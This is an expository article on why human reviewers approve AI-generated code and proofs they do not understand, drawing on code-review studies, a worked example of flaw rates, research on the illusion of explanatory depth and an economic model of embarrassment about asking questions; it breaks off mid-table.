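# Getting reviewers of AI work to say when they do not understand it

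## What a reviewer's approval of AI work is taken to show

AI systems now write mathematical proofs and a large share of new software. Before anyone relies on this work, a reviewer (often called an "overseer" by people who work on AI safety) usually has to look at it and accept it. The acceptance is recorded, for example as a green tick beside a code change or an editor's letter agreeing to publish. Other people then treat that record as evidence that somebody competent read the work, understood it and found nothing wrong.

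Reviewers sometimes approve AI work they did not fully understand. They may have followed its general purpose but not the details, or seen that the tests passed and hoped the work was correct. If they don't mention this, the record looks the same as if they had understood every line. A *silent approval* is an approval from a reviewer who did not understand some material part of the work and did not say so.

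### How people review code and proofs

Programmers on a shared project rarely edit the main copy of the code directly. Instead, an engineer submits a set of changes for review. On GitHub, a widely used host for code, this set is called a *pull request*. Facebook's engineers call it a "diff", Google's call it a "changelist", and most open-source projects call it a "patch", according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022). The reviewer compares the new code with the old and can comment on particular lines, ask for changes, or approve. Each revision starts the process again until the two sides reach a conclusion. Once the reviewer has approved and the automated tests pass, the engineer can *merge* the change, which makes it part of the main code. Many approvals consist only of "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".

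Mathematical proofs are reviewed more slowly than code. The author sends a paper to a journal, and an editor asks one or more referees who know the area to read it. A referee tries to follow each step of the argument, writes down errors and questions, and recommends that the editor accept the paper, ask for a revision or reject it. A proof in ordinary prose has no test suite, so the journal relies almost entirely on the referee's understanding. For some work, the author, human or machine, writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. They may also not understand why the theorem holds, but this does less harm when a program has already verified that it does. Code seldom comes with a guarantee that covers everything its users want from it.

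### What agents submit, and who relies on the approval

A coding agent is an AI system that can inspect a project's code, edit files and open a pull request with varying amounts of human direction. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that AIDev, a public dataset used by several of the studies below, contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents across 116,211 projects, up to 1 August 2025. These submissions tend to look finished. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out that a pull request may have a polished description and its own generated tests and still leave the reviewer unsure about edge cases or how the change fits the rest of the project. They separate correctness from what they call reviewability. A correct change can be very hard to review if nobody explains the reason for it, while an incomplete change can be easy to review if its author states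 the intent and the open doubts.

Colleagues rely on the approval most directly, since they build on the merged code without rereading it. Users rely on it without knowing that it exists. Others read the history later, including auditors, compliance officers and engineers tracing a fault, all of whom Voss lists in *The Merge Is the Signature*, an undated essay by a practitioner. Voss observes that the record can look the same to them whether somebody understood the change, somebody just opened it and clicked, or an automatic rule merged it with nobody looking. AI developers may also use the history, to train models on records of what people accepted.

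Some projects have written their reliance on human judgment into policy. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found rules about AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub; 74% of those policies require human involvement. Reviewers also describe approval as a matter of their own understanding, and more so for AI work. The paper reports on 239 practitioners who answered matched questions about human and AI pull requests. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve, 55.2% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves for AI work, compared with 28.5% for human work. Reliance on tests fell from 41.0% for human work to 23.8% for AI work. A colleague or auditor therefore has some reason to read an approval as a claim of understanding, since that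 is roughly what reviewers say they mean by it.

### Three routes to an approval without understanding

Here, confusion means a reviewer's failure to understand what a piece of work does, why it does it, or why it is correct. Suppose an AI agent submits a change to how an online shop retries failed card payments, and the new code charges some customers twice when the bank's reply is late.

One reviewer reads the retry code, misunderstands how it handles late replies, and approves it. Nothing felt difficult, so the reviewer has no doubt to report. Generated code may make this *unnoticed confusion* more likely. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) says bugs in such code are hard to spot because it looks polished. Of the 158 respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* who described AI work as harder to approve, 29.1% gave plausible but wrong code as a reason.

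Another reviewer reaches a thirty-second delay in the code and realizes they cannot work out what it is for. But two colleagues are waiting for the merge, asking might sound stupid, and the tests pass, so the reviewer approves the code without saying that they do not understand the delay.

A third reviewer says, "I don't understand why this waits thirty seconds." This is a *confusion report*. It records that the reviewer did not understand a named part of the work, without claiming that the part is wrong. The author replies that everything passes, somebody senior wants the feature out by Friday, and the reviewer gives way and approves. This is not strictly a silent approval, because the reviewer spoke. But if the question was asked in a chat window and the project's history recorded only the approval, an auditor could not tell it from a silent one.

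These cases need different remedies. Making it safer or more rewarding to admit confusion can help a reviewer who is hiding it, but not one who sincerely believes they understood. That reviewer needs a test of their understanding, such as having to predict what the code does when the bank's response arrives late. If the reviewer raised a question and others overrode it, the fault lies with whoever can merge the code without answering the question.

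### Laziness, haste and over-trust

Laziness, time pressure and too much trust in the machine can each lead a reviewer to approve AI work without saying that they do not understand it. People who complain about rubber-stamping usually blame these causes, but fixing them would still leave some silent approvals in place.

A reviewer can try hard to understand a piece of work and still fail. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of how well people understand code they produced with AI help, found that users who reviewed an agent's edits file by file understood more than users who accepted everything automatically, but less than the average for people who worked with a chatbot instead of an agent. There seems to be a limit to how well people can understand finished work by inspecting it, at least with the review tools in that study.

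A shortage of time explains why a reviewer fails to understand something, but not why they would approve it anyway, since they can openly refuse. Osmani (2026) describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-written pull request of about 13,000 lines because nobody had the capacity to review it. They lost whatever value the code had, but they left no false impression in the record that someone had understood it.

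The surveys show little over-trust, meaning a belief that the machine has probably got the work right. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of respondents gave AI pull requests less initial trust than human ones. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for 2026; 96% said that they do not fully trust AI-generated code, yet only 48% always verify it before committing it. Many developers who distrust AI code therefore still sometimes commit it unverified. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label gave the author as a human or an AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but greater complexity raised the acceptance of incorrect revisions. If deference to machines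 were driving the bad approvals, one would expect the label to matter. The effect of complexity fits a failure of understanding better, although the experiment measured acceptance and not comprehension.

It is hard to tell from review records why reviewers approve AI work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Line comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. The researchers consider whether reviewers had learned that the agents deserved trust, whether a growing backlog pushed them to approve, or whether approving had become a habit. They favour habit under a growing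 workload, but acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Reviewers would produce the same numbers whether they commented less because the code got better or because they gave up trying to follow it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but found no matching shift towards low-effort language in the comments, so their wording does not settle the question either.

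### How things stood in late 2026

The most recent figures come from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and would clearly benefit if human reviewers were seen as overstretched. Kerner (2026) reported the results in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*, published on 24 November by the technology news site VentureBeat. 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI changes as thoroughly as human ones. Another 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

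Those answers do not give a rate of silent approval, because LeadDev's published figures do not include how often reviewers with a gap in understanding said so. "Not every detail" might leave out a formatting helper or the payment logic, and a reviewer who is less than very confident may still understand most of a change. Still, most respondents describe their own understanding as partial, so it would be odd to treat the 82% figure for manual review as a measure of how much review is done with understanding. Other answers suggest why their understanding is partial. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects might spread through a system, and 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

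LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and only 14% named the person who approved it. This suggests that many engineers attach less responsibility to an approval than an auditor might assume, although some of the gap may arise because the scenario barely involves a human approver.

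GitHub records show a much lower rate of human review than 82%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The record shows no review for 61.4% of them, review by AI agents alone for 22.7%, and some visible human participation for 15.9%. Even when humans took part, they often contributed little. Of their comments, 28.4% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and the researchers' category for genuine human review includes remarks such as "lgtm" and "thanks".

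When Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects, visible human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% and 30.8%. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people scrutinise each other's work but approve agents' work unchecked. However, humans working without AI reviewers handled 25.2% of the reviewed human pull requests and only 8.1% of the reviewed agent ones. The researchers had to count every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell a silent approval from no review. Their 15.9% figure may therefore leave out people who read the code carefully and had nothing to add.

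The data are also old for this field. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected fuller project histories and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. That brings the GitHub record closer to what LeadDev's respondents said. However, 40.1% of agent pull requests had been examined only by the developer who started the agent, while the equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

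Reviewers were approving code without comment before coding agents existed. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, studied five large software projects and found that 64.7% of pull requests had reviews with no comments. They then read a number of reviews by hand and judged the comment-free ones superficial 3.5 times as often as the others. Comment-free approvals also had more "late commits", meaning code added after the reviewer had signed off. The study found no statistical evidence that the issues behind them were more likely to reopen, so the harm is less clear than the superficiality. Reviews without line comments are still normal now that agents write code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no line comments, whether it came from an agent or a human. Plenty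 of those reviewers presumably understood what they approved, but reviewers who did not understand also left no comments, so the absence of comments is almost no evidence either way.

### What silence does to the error rate: a worked example

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes from its agents, and 50 of them contain a serious flaw. The team's reviewers understand 600 of the changes and approve the other 400 without understanding them. Flaws are equally common in both groups. In the changes they understand, the reviewers catch 80% of the flaws, and they never reject sound work.

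| | Changes | Flawed | Flaws caught | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 600 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Not understood | 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 24 | 26 |

The reviewers reject 24 changes and approve 976. Of those 976, 26 are flawed, or 2.7%.

If the reviewers file a confusion report on each of the 400 changes instead of approving it, they approve 576, of which 6 (1.0%) are flawed. The reports cover 20 of the 26 flawed changes that would otherwise have been approved, even though the reviewers spot no additional bugs.

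Let *f* be the share of changes with a flaw, *u* the share that reviewers understand, and *c* the chance that they catch a flaw in a change they understand. If reviewers silently approve changes they don't understand, the share of approved changes that are flawed is *f*(1 − *uc*) / (1 − *fuc*). If they report those changes instead, the share is *f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*), which doesn't depend on *u*. Suppose the agents' work gets harder and reviewers now understand only 300 changes in 1,000. With silent approval, the flaw rate among approved changes rises to 3.8%, while the record shows 988 approvals, slightly more than before. With reporting, the flaw rate stays at 1.0%, and the record shows 700 reports of changes that reviewers didn't understand.

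These rates depend a fair amount on the assumptions. If flaws are twice as common in the changes that reviewers cannot follow, which seems plausible for complicated code, the gap widens, to 3.3% without reports of confusion and 0.7% with them. The assumption most likely to be wrong in a way that narrows the gap is that reviewers notice all of their confusion. If they notice only half of it, they report 200 changes and approve 776, of which 16 are flawed, and the rate falls only to 2.1%.

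The drawback is that 400 changes are still unresolved, and 380 of them are sound. If the team can find second reviewers who understand these changes and catch 80% of flaws, it ends up with 960 approvals, 10 of them flawed, after 25 further reviews for each flaw caught. Otherwise, it can ask the agents for smaller or better-explained changes, or reject all 400 and lose the 380 sound ones. It could also merge all 400, which puts the flaw rate back at 2.7%, but an engineer who later investigated a failure would at least know which 400 changes to check first.

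## What confusion is, and why reviewers often miss their own

A reviewer can report confusion only after noticing it, and people are often poor judges of how well they understand something. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes comprehension as both the competency reviewers need most and their greatest challenge, and adds that researchers know little about how developers form their understanding during a review.

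### Four reactions to a piece of code

A confused reviewer fails to understand what a piece of work does, why it does it, or why it is correct. Reviewers also say "I'm not sure about this" when they disagree with a decision, suspect a bug, or have a well-founded doubt about something the code cannot tell them. The payment code of an online shop could provoke any of these reactions. Here is a case of confusion:

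```python
if order.id % 7 == 0:
    ledger.flush()
```

The reviewer can read these lines and see that the program writes its pending ledger entries to disk whenever the order number is divisible by seven. But they can't tell why it does this for some orders and not others, or what would go wrong if it didn't. They have no opinion on whether the code is right, because they don't know what it is for.

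Now a case of disagreement:

```python
for attempt in range(10):
    if charge(card, amount).ok:
        break
```

The reviewer knows that the shop will try a card up to ten times, and that the author wants to save sales that would otherwise fail. The reviewer still prefers three attempts, because they think a bank might treat ten as fraud. Explaining the retries again won't change their mind.

A reviewer who suspects a bug has a more definite complaint:

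```python
MAX_ATTEMPTS = 3
if attempts_made > MAX_ATTEMPTS:
    give_up(order)
```

They think the `>` should be `>=`, because otherwise the shop will make a fourth attempt before it gives up. Anyone can check this by running the code with a card that always fails.

The last case is calibrated doubt:

```python
reply = bank.charge(card, amount, timeout=5)
```

A reviewer checking a program that waits five seconds for a bank to respond may understand the code but not know whether five seconds is long enough, because that depends on the bank's servers. The reviewer thinks there is about an 80% chance that it is. Rereading the code won't resolve this doubt, but a week of data on the bank's response times might. Someone's doubts are calibrated if the things they consider 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time.

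These reactions can turn into one another. For example, if the reviewer asks about the ledger and the author can't give a reason for the seven either, the confusion becomes suspicion. The reactions are still worth distinguishing because a confused reviewer needs an explanation, while a disagreement needs someone with the authority to decide. A reviewer who doesn't notice their confusion has none of these reactions.

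### What confused reviewers write down

Much of what researchers know about confusion in code review comes from the software researchers Felipe Ebert, Fernando Castor, Nicole Novielli and Alexander Serebrenik. They count any uncertainty or lack of knowledge as confusion, which is broader than the definition above, so their counts include calibrated doubt and some disagreement.

Ebert, Castor and colleagues looked for confusion in Android's public code review comments in *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews* (2017). They downloaded 140,006 reviews, removed comments by known bots, and kept only comments with wording that can signal uncertainty, such as "maybe" or "sort of". That left 91,658 general comments about a change as a whole and 116,292 inline comments attached to particular lines. Four raters, all with at least a master's degree in computer science, then read a random sample of 400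 comments of each kind and judged whether the writer was confused. They had instructions to ignore uncertainty that was only polite, as when a reviewer writes "maybe add tests" and means "add tests".

Among comments that had already passed the filter for uncertain wording, the raters found confusion in 18% of the general ones and 21% of the inline ones. If the filter lost few confused comments, people would have expressed confusion in roughly 2% of all general comments and 9% of all inline ones. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59 for general comments and 0.49 for inline ones, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So even careful readers often can't tell from a comment whether its writer was confused.

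The team then trained classifiers to do the same job. For inline comments, the best-balanced classifier found 58% of the confused comments, and 43% of the comments it flagged were actually confused. A current language model would probably do better, but no classifier can find confusion that reviewers didn't write down.

### What confused reviewers do

Some confusion leaves no trace in review comments, so researchers have to ask reviewers about it. Ebert, Castor and colleagues surveyed developers in three rounds for *Confusion in Code Reviews* (2019) and received 54 valid responses. They sent the first round to 4,645 addresses of Android developers and got only 17 of those responses. They recruited the other respondents through Facebook and Twitter. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough at best.

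Of those who answered, 41% said they were confused at least half the time when reviewing other people's changes, and only 10% said never. For changes they had written themselves, 12% were confused at least half the time. Eighty percent of the respondents had more than two years of reviewing experience. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in confusion between more and less experienced reviewers, although a test on about fifty people could easily miss one.

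The 41% is a share of people, while the small Android figure is the share of comments that express confusion, so the gap between them doesn't show that reviewers hide most of their confusion. A reviewer who is confused by a change may leave ten comments, only one of which is a question. Still, if experienced reviewers are confused this often, the comments probably don't capture most of it.

The researchers sorted excerpts from the survey answers, together with 307 Android comments that expressed confusion, into topics. They ended up with 30 reasons for confusion, 14 impacts and 13 coping strategies. The five most common of each were:

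| Reasons (507 excerpts) | Impacts (98 excerpts) | Coping strategies (116 excerpts) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rationale: 66 | Delay: 31 | Asking for information: 36 |
| Discussion of non-functional aspects: 49 | Lower review quality: 11 | Getting to know the existing code: 28 |
| Unfamiliar existing code: 47 | Additional discussion: 11 | Discussing it off-line: 12 |
| Lack of programming skills: 40 | Lower confidence: 10 | Giving or accepting suggestions: 10 |
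| Unsure how the system behaves: 37 | Blind approval: 8 | Resolving a disagreement: 6 |

"Missing rationale" means the reviewer can see what changed but not why. "Non-functional aspects" are qualities such as speed and readability, as opposed to what the code computes. Some of these excerpts aren't confusion in the narrower sense. For example, one Android reviewer tried a patch, couldn't measure any difference in transfer speed, and seems to have understood the claim well enough to doubt it.

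Missing rationale is likely to be a bigger problem with AI work, because reviewers usually ask the author for it, and the person who prompted the agent may not know why the code is the way it is. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how they verify non-trivial logic. For human pull requests, 70.9% said they request clarification from the author, while for AI pull requests, 50.0% said they request it from the person who prompted the AI. The share who rewrite part of the logic themselves was 11.1% for human pull requests and 20.5% for AI ones. Reviewers can ask the agent instead and will get an answer quickly, but some respondents complained of explanations that left them less certain.

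The eight excerpts about blind approval are the most direct evidence that some reviewers know they are confused and approve the change anyway, without saying so. One respondent described the practice as "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing", and called it clearly the worst outcome, the way serious bugs reach production. Another listed assuming the best of the change as a way of coping. We can't tell from eight excerpts out of 98 how often reviewers do this.

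When the researchers sorted the Android comments, they found reasons for confusion but no impacts or coping strategies. This is to be expected, since a reviewer who decides to approve blindly is unlikely to say so in the review. Two colleagues who sort out their confusion in person also leave no record of it there, though they aren't hiding anything. Ebert and colleagues warn that these gaps threaten any study based only on records from review tools.

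### Confusion that feels like understanding

A survey can only detect confusion that people remember having. *The Five Orders of Ignorance* (Phillip Armour, 2000), which is about software projects, distinguishes a lack of knowledge, where you know that you don't know something, from a lack of awareness, where you don't know that you don't know it. These correspond to noticed and unnoticed confusion.

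The best-known evidence that people overrate their understanding comes from *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), which reports twelve studies by the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. In the basic experiment, students learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of what low, middling and high ratings mean. They then rated how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. Later they answered a question that requires a grasp of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

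After trying to write the explanations, the students rated themselves lower on average. Nobody had told them anything new about zippers. While trying to explain, they had found gaps in their understanding that they hadn't noticed when they gave the first rating. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Rozenblit and Keil ran similar studies on other kinds of knowledge to check whether any difficult writing task makes people more modest. People's ratings fell much less when they had to recall facts, such as the capitals of countries, and there was little sign of the illusion when they described procedures, such as how to bake cookies, or recounted the plots of films. So the effect is specific to explaining how something works, or at least far stronger there.

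Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, and most of them seem to apply to code. People can work out part of a mechanism while looking at it, and mistake this for knowing it from memory. They confuse knowing what a part is for with knowing how it works. They seldom have to give full explanations, so they get little feedback on how good their explanations are. An explanation also has no obvious end, so it's much harder to tell whether you have finished explaining a lock than whether you have recalled the capital of Peru.

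A reviewer might read a function called `retry_safely` and feel they understand how it keeps a retry safe, because they know its purpose from the name and the code is neatly laid out and commented. Then a colleague asks what happens if the bank approves the first charge but its reply arrives after the second charge has gone out, and the reviewer realizes they have no idea. They had followed every line without understanding why the lines together prevent a double charge.

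The experiments tested students on household objects, and code reviewers may be better or worse than those students at judging their own understanding. Reviewers have training, and they can go back to the code to fill a gap, which the students couldn't do with a lock. But having the code in view may strengthen the impression that they already understand it. The finding on procedures also complicates the comparison, because a program is a kind of procedure. Reviewers may be fairly good judges of whether they can follow the steps, and much worse judges of whether they understand why the steps give the right result in unusual conditions. Similarly, a referee can follow each paragraph of a proof without seeing that one step doesn't lead to the next. Repeating the experiment with reviewers and real pull requests would take few resources, and the result would be more useful than further argument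 from experiments on household objects.

Some gaps in understanding don't make a reviewer feel confused. Suppose an agent writes a function to format prices when the project already has one. The new function may be short and clear, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the old one won't feel confused, because the old one isn't in the pull request.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this happens. The researchers used a language model to score how closely each new function in 617 pull requests from one busy Python project, crewAI, resembled existing code, even when the wording differed. They kept the score of the worst duplicate in each pull request. These scores averaged 0.29 for agents, nearly twice the 0.15 for humans. The researchers also used an emotion classifier on review comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work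 showed less anger and disgust than comments on humans' work, and were more often neutral. The paper concludes that reviewers overlook duplication because the code looks plausible and works.

The redundancy result is more convincing than the conclusion about reviewers. Huang and colleagues did not check whether reviewers of the most redundant pull requests mentioned the duplication, and a calm tone is poor evidence that reviewers missed it. People may be less inclined to get angry when there is no human author. The emotion classifier was also trained on general English text, so it may misread technical comments.

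### Complex code and wrong acceptances

In the experiment by Singh and colleagues mentioned earlier, people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex (*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, 2026). This suggests that reviewers don't usually notice when they are out of their depth, or don't act on it when they do, because one might otherwise expect them to become more cautious as code gets harder.

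The experiment concerned *code revisions*, small replacements for a snippet of code, proposed in response to a reviewer's comment. On GitHub, another participant can accept one with a single click. The researchers suspected that this convenience can make reviewers less careful with complex code, which takes up more of their attention and leaves them less certain. Reviewers may then fall back on rules of thumb and accept the ready-made suggestion.

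Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included one such revision. The researchers controlled for whether the revision was correct and counted wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections.

They found no supported effect of the human or AI label on its own, and no supported evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. This doesn't prove that labels make no difference, and smaller experiments summarised by Rahman and colleagues point to some effects. In one, by Huang, Leach and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they believed a machine had written them. In another, Tang and colleagues found that 28 participants put more effort into some kinds of checking when they knew the code came from a language model. But marking a change as AI-written doesn't look like a reliable way to stop reviewers from accepting wrong code they can't follow.

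The experiment doesn't show how much of the confusion was unnoticed. Some participants who accepted a wrong revision probably misread the code and felt sure they were right. Others may have known they didn't understand it and clicked "accept" anyway, perhaps because a mistake in an experiment has no consequences. Singh and colleagues recorded participants' decisions but not whether they thought they understood the code. Asking each participant to explain the revision after deciding would have helped distinguish these cases.

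### What reviewers say they would do

Reviewers describe themselves as considerably more careful than this. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners what they typically do when one part of a change is probably not wrong but they can't verify it in the time they have. For pull requests written by humans, 44.7% said they would request specific evidence before approving, 19.8% would approve and document the uncertainty, 19.4% would block the change until someone resolved it, and 11.0% would ask another reviewer.

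For AI pull requests, the share who would block rose to 43.9%, and the share who would request evidence fell to 28.7%. Another 16.5% would bring in another reviewer, and only 5.5% would approve and document the uncertainty. Overall, 41.4% of people gave a stricter answer for AI work than for human work, 11.7% gave a more lenient one, and the rest treated both alike.

The survey can't establish that silent approval of AI work is rare, even if the responses suggest it, because the listed answers did not include approving and saying nothing. A respondent who usually does that could have chosen "it varies" and explained, but few people would volunteer it. Respondents were also asked what they do when they are uncertain, so their answers don't cover confusion they fail to notice.

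It's also easier to block an imaginary pull request than a real one. In the survey, no colleague is waiting for the merge, and nobody will see the reviewer admit to being stuck. People may also remember the times they blocked a pull request better than the times they let one through. The order of the questions could have widened the gap between human and AI work, because respondents always answered about human pull requests first, with the AI version on the same page. Someone who sees the two side by side may feel they should be stricter with the AI.

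But the respondents were anonymous, and they did not take every chance to look strict. Half of them gave the same criterion for approving human and AI work. In the companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked which review habits people had adopted or dropped since AI pull requests became common. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 125 described checking more actively, for instance by running the code themselves or reading tests they would once have skimmed. These are still self-reports, but they are specific enough that most are unlikely to be invented. Many reviewers probably do become stricter with AI work when they know they are unsure.

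In the companion paper, respondents also rated how likely they were to accept eight types of change without further explanation, given that the automated tests had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
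| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex feature logic | 11.7% | 7.5% |

The largest drop is for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. Tests can pass even when a refactoring has changed behaviour they don't cover, so the reviewer has to either trust the author that the behaviour is the same or work it out. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps between the columns as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and asked about additional *human* explanation.

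In the survey, people become far less willing to accept a change as it gets more complicated, but in the experiment, complexity made them more likely to accept a wrong one. Both results can be right, because survey respondents are given a label, such as "concurrency" or "complex feature logic", and asked for their policy, while a reviewer at work has to notice that the policy applies. For example, an agent might describe a change as cleanup when it also alters when the shop treats a payment as final. About three quarters of respondents say they would probably accept AI cleanup without asking for an explanation, so a reviewer with that policy who misses the payment change would follow their own rules and still approve something they hadn't understood.

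### How far honesty can go

Suppose reviewers notice their confusion in a share *n* of the changes they don't understand, and report it in a share *r* of those cases. Their reports then cover *n* × *r* of all the changes they don't understand. If a team makes admitting confusion less embarrassing or damaging, *r* goes up. But even if everybody becomes perfectly honest, the reports can't cover more than *n*.

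In the earlier example of a team whose reviewers don't understand 400 of 1,000 changes, the share of approved changes with a flaw would be:

| | Reviewers report a fifth of the confusion they notice | Reviewers report all the confusion they notice |
|---|---|---|
| They notice half their confusion | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| They notice all of it | 2.5% | 1.0% |

With no reports, the figure is 2.7%. It improves a lot when reviewers both notice more of their confusion and report it more honestly. Greater honesty alone helps a little if they still miss half of their confusion, and better noticing alone helps hardly at all if they still hide most of what they notice.

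The table assumes that reviewers are as likely to notice their confusion about flawed changes as about sound ones, which may be too optimistic. Code that is wrong but plausible might be less likely to feel confusing. Suppose reviewers still notice their confusion about 200 of the 400 changes, but only 5 of those are among the 20 flawed ones. If they report all 200, they approve 776 changes, of which 21 (2.7%) have a flaw. That is no better than if they had said nothing, and the team would have 200 honest reports to deal with.

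Reducing the social penalty for admitting confusion might also help people notice more of it. When one reviewer asks why the ledger only flushes on some orders, a colleague who thought they understood may realize that they can't answer. A reviewer who expects no penalty for being confused may look harder for gaps in their own understanding. These effects seem plausible, but they depend on somebody noticing something first, so a test of understanding is still needed to find confusion that nobody has noticed.

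To get a rough idea of whether reviewers are hiding their confusion or failing to notice it, a team can pick some recently approved changes and ask the reviewers, in private and with no consequences, to explain how the changes work. Reviewers who say straight away that they never really followed the change had noticed their confusion and kept quiet about it. Those who begin confidently and then get stuck had not noticed, so telling them it was safe to speak up would not have helped.

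## Embarrassment and the cost of asking

Reviewers who notice that they are confused may still keep quiet because asking would be embarrassing. Economists have turned this familiar feeling into an argument with explicit premises:

1. Asking a question reveals that you need help.
2. Able people need help less often than others do.
3. So people who see you ask will lower their estimate of your ability.
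4. You care about their estimate.
5. So you will sometimes stay silent even when the answer is worth more to you than the time and effort of asking.

This argument holds even if everyone is kind and rational. Your colleagues draw a sensible inference from what they see, and you correctly predict that they will.

Premise 2 is less obvious for code review than for school arithmetic. In their small survey, Ebert and colleagues found no clear link between experience and confusion. An able reviewer may ask more questions than a weak one, because they notice more gaps. How asking reflects on a reviewer probably depends on the question. Asking what happens if the bank's reply arrives after the second charge makes a reviewer look sharp, while asking what it means to flush a ledger does not. If so, reviewers will readily ask impressive questions and keep the basic ones to themselves.

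### Signalling cost and shame

People can dread asking for two reasons, which Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, separate with a simple model. Someone is deciding whether to put a question to an adviser. Let *V* be the value of the answer, minus the time and trouble of getting it. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the adviser will assign to this person being able if they ask, and *p*₀ the probability if they don't. In the version that the economists fitted to their data, the person asks when

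*V* > λ(*p*₀ − *p*₁) + γ(½ − *p*₁)

The term λ(*p*₀ − *p*₁) is the *signalling cost*, the loss of reputation that the person expects from asking. The term γ(½ − *p*₁) is *shame*, the discomfort of showing ignorance to somebody who has a low opinion of one's ability, whether or not the question changed that opinion. The numbers λ and γ measure how much the person cares about each.

Suppose a colleague would think it 60% likely that a reviewer is able if the reviewer stays silent, and 40% likely if the reviewer asks a question. The signalling cost is then 0.2λ and the shame is 0.1γ. If the colleague is already certain that the reviewer is not able, a question can't worsen that opinion, so the signalling cost is zero, but the shame rises to 0.5γ. Signalling cost should therefore fade as colleagues get to know each other, while shame can last indefinitely.

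In this model, people who badly need an answer still ask, but they skip useful questions when the embarrassment of asking outweighs the benefit. A reviewer might, for example, not ask about an odd thirty-second delay in code that passes all its tests.

The damage that asking does to someone's reputation can also reinforce itself. If only desperate people ask, a question is strong evidence of low ability, so everyone else has more reason to keep quiet. If people ask all the time, a question is weak evidence and does little damage. When people care a moderate amount about their reputation, the same group could settle into either habit, and a temporary push, such as a one-off reward for asking, might move it from keeping quiet to asking. Shame doesn't work this way, so if it is the main obstacle, people will ask more only if the group's norms or their own feelings change.

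### An experiment in seventy villages

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested the model on 1,247 pairs of villagers in Karnataka, in southern India. In each pair, the seeker would guess on the third day which of two boxes held a prize, worth on average more than a day's wage. The seeker was entitled to between one and five clues, each of which pointed to the correct box 55% of the time. Seekers could instead give up those clues and usually get more clues by visiting their partner, the adviser, to collect a voucher. The researchers recorded which seekers made the visit.

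Everyone had taken a short puzzle test beforehand. In some villages, the researchers set the seeker's own number of clues at random. In others, they gave more clues to seekers with higher scores, so a seeker who came for extra clues had probably done badly on the test. They also varied whether the adviser learned the seeker's score, whether or not the seeker came. Everyone knew the rules in their village.

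The table shows the share of seekers with low scores and few clues who visited their adviser. All figures except 20.9% are adjusted estimates.

| | Score kept private | Adviser told the score |
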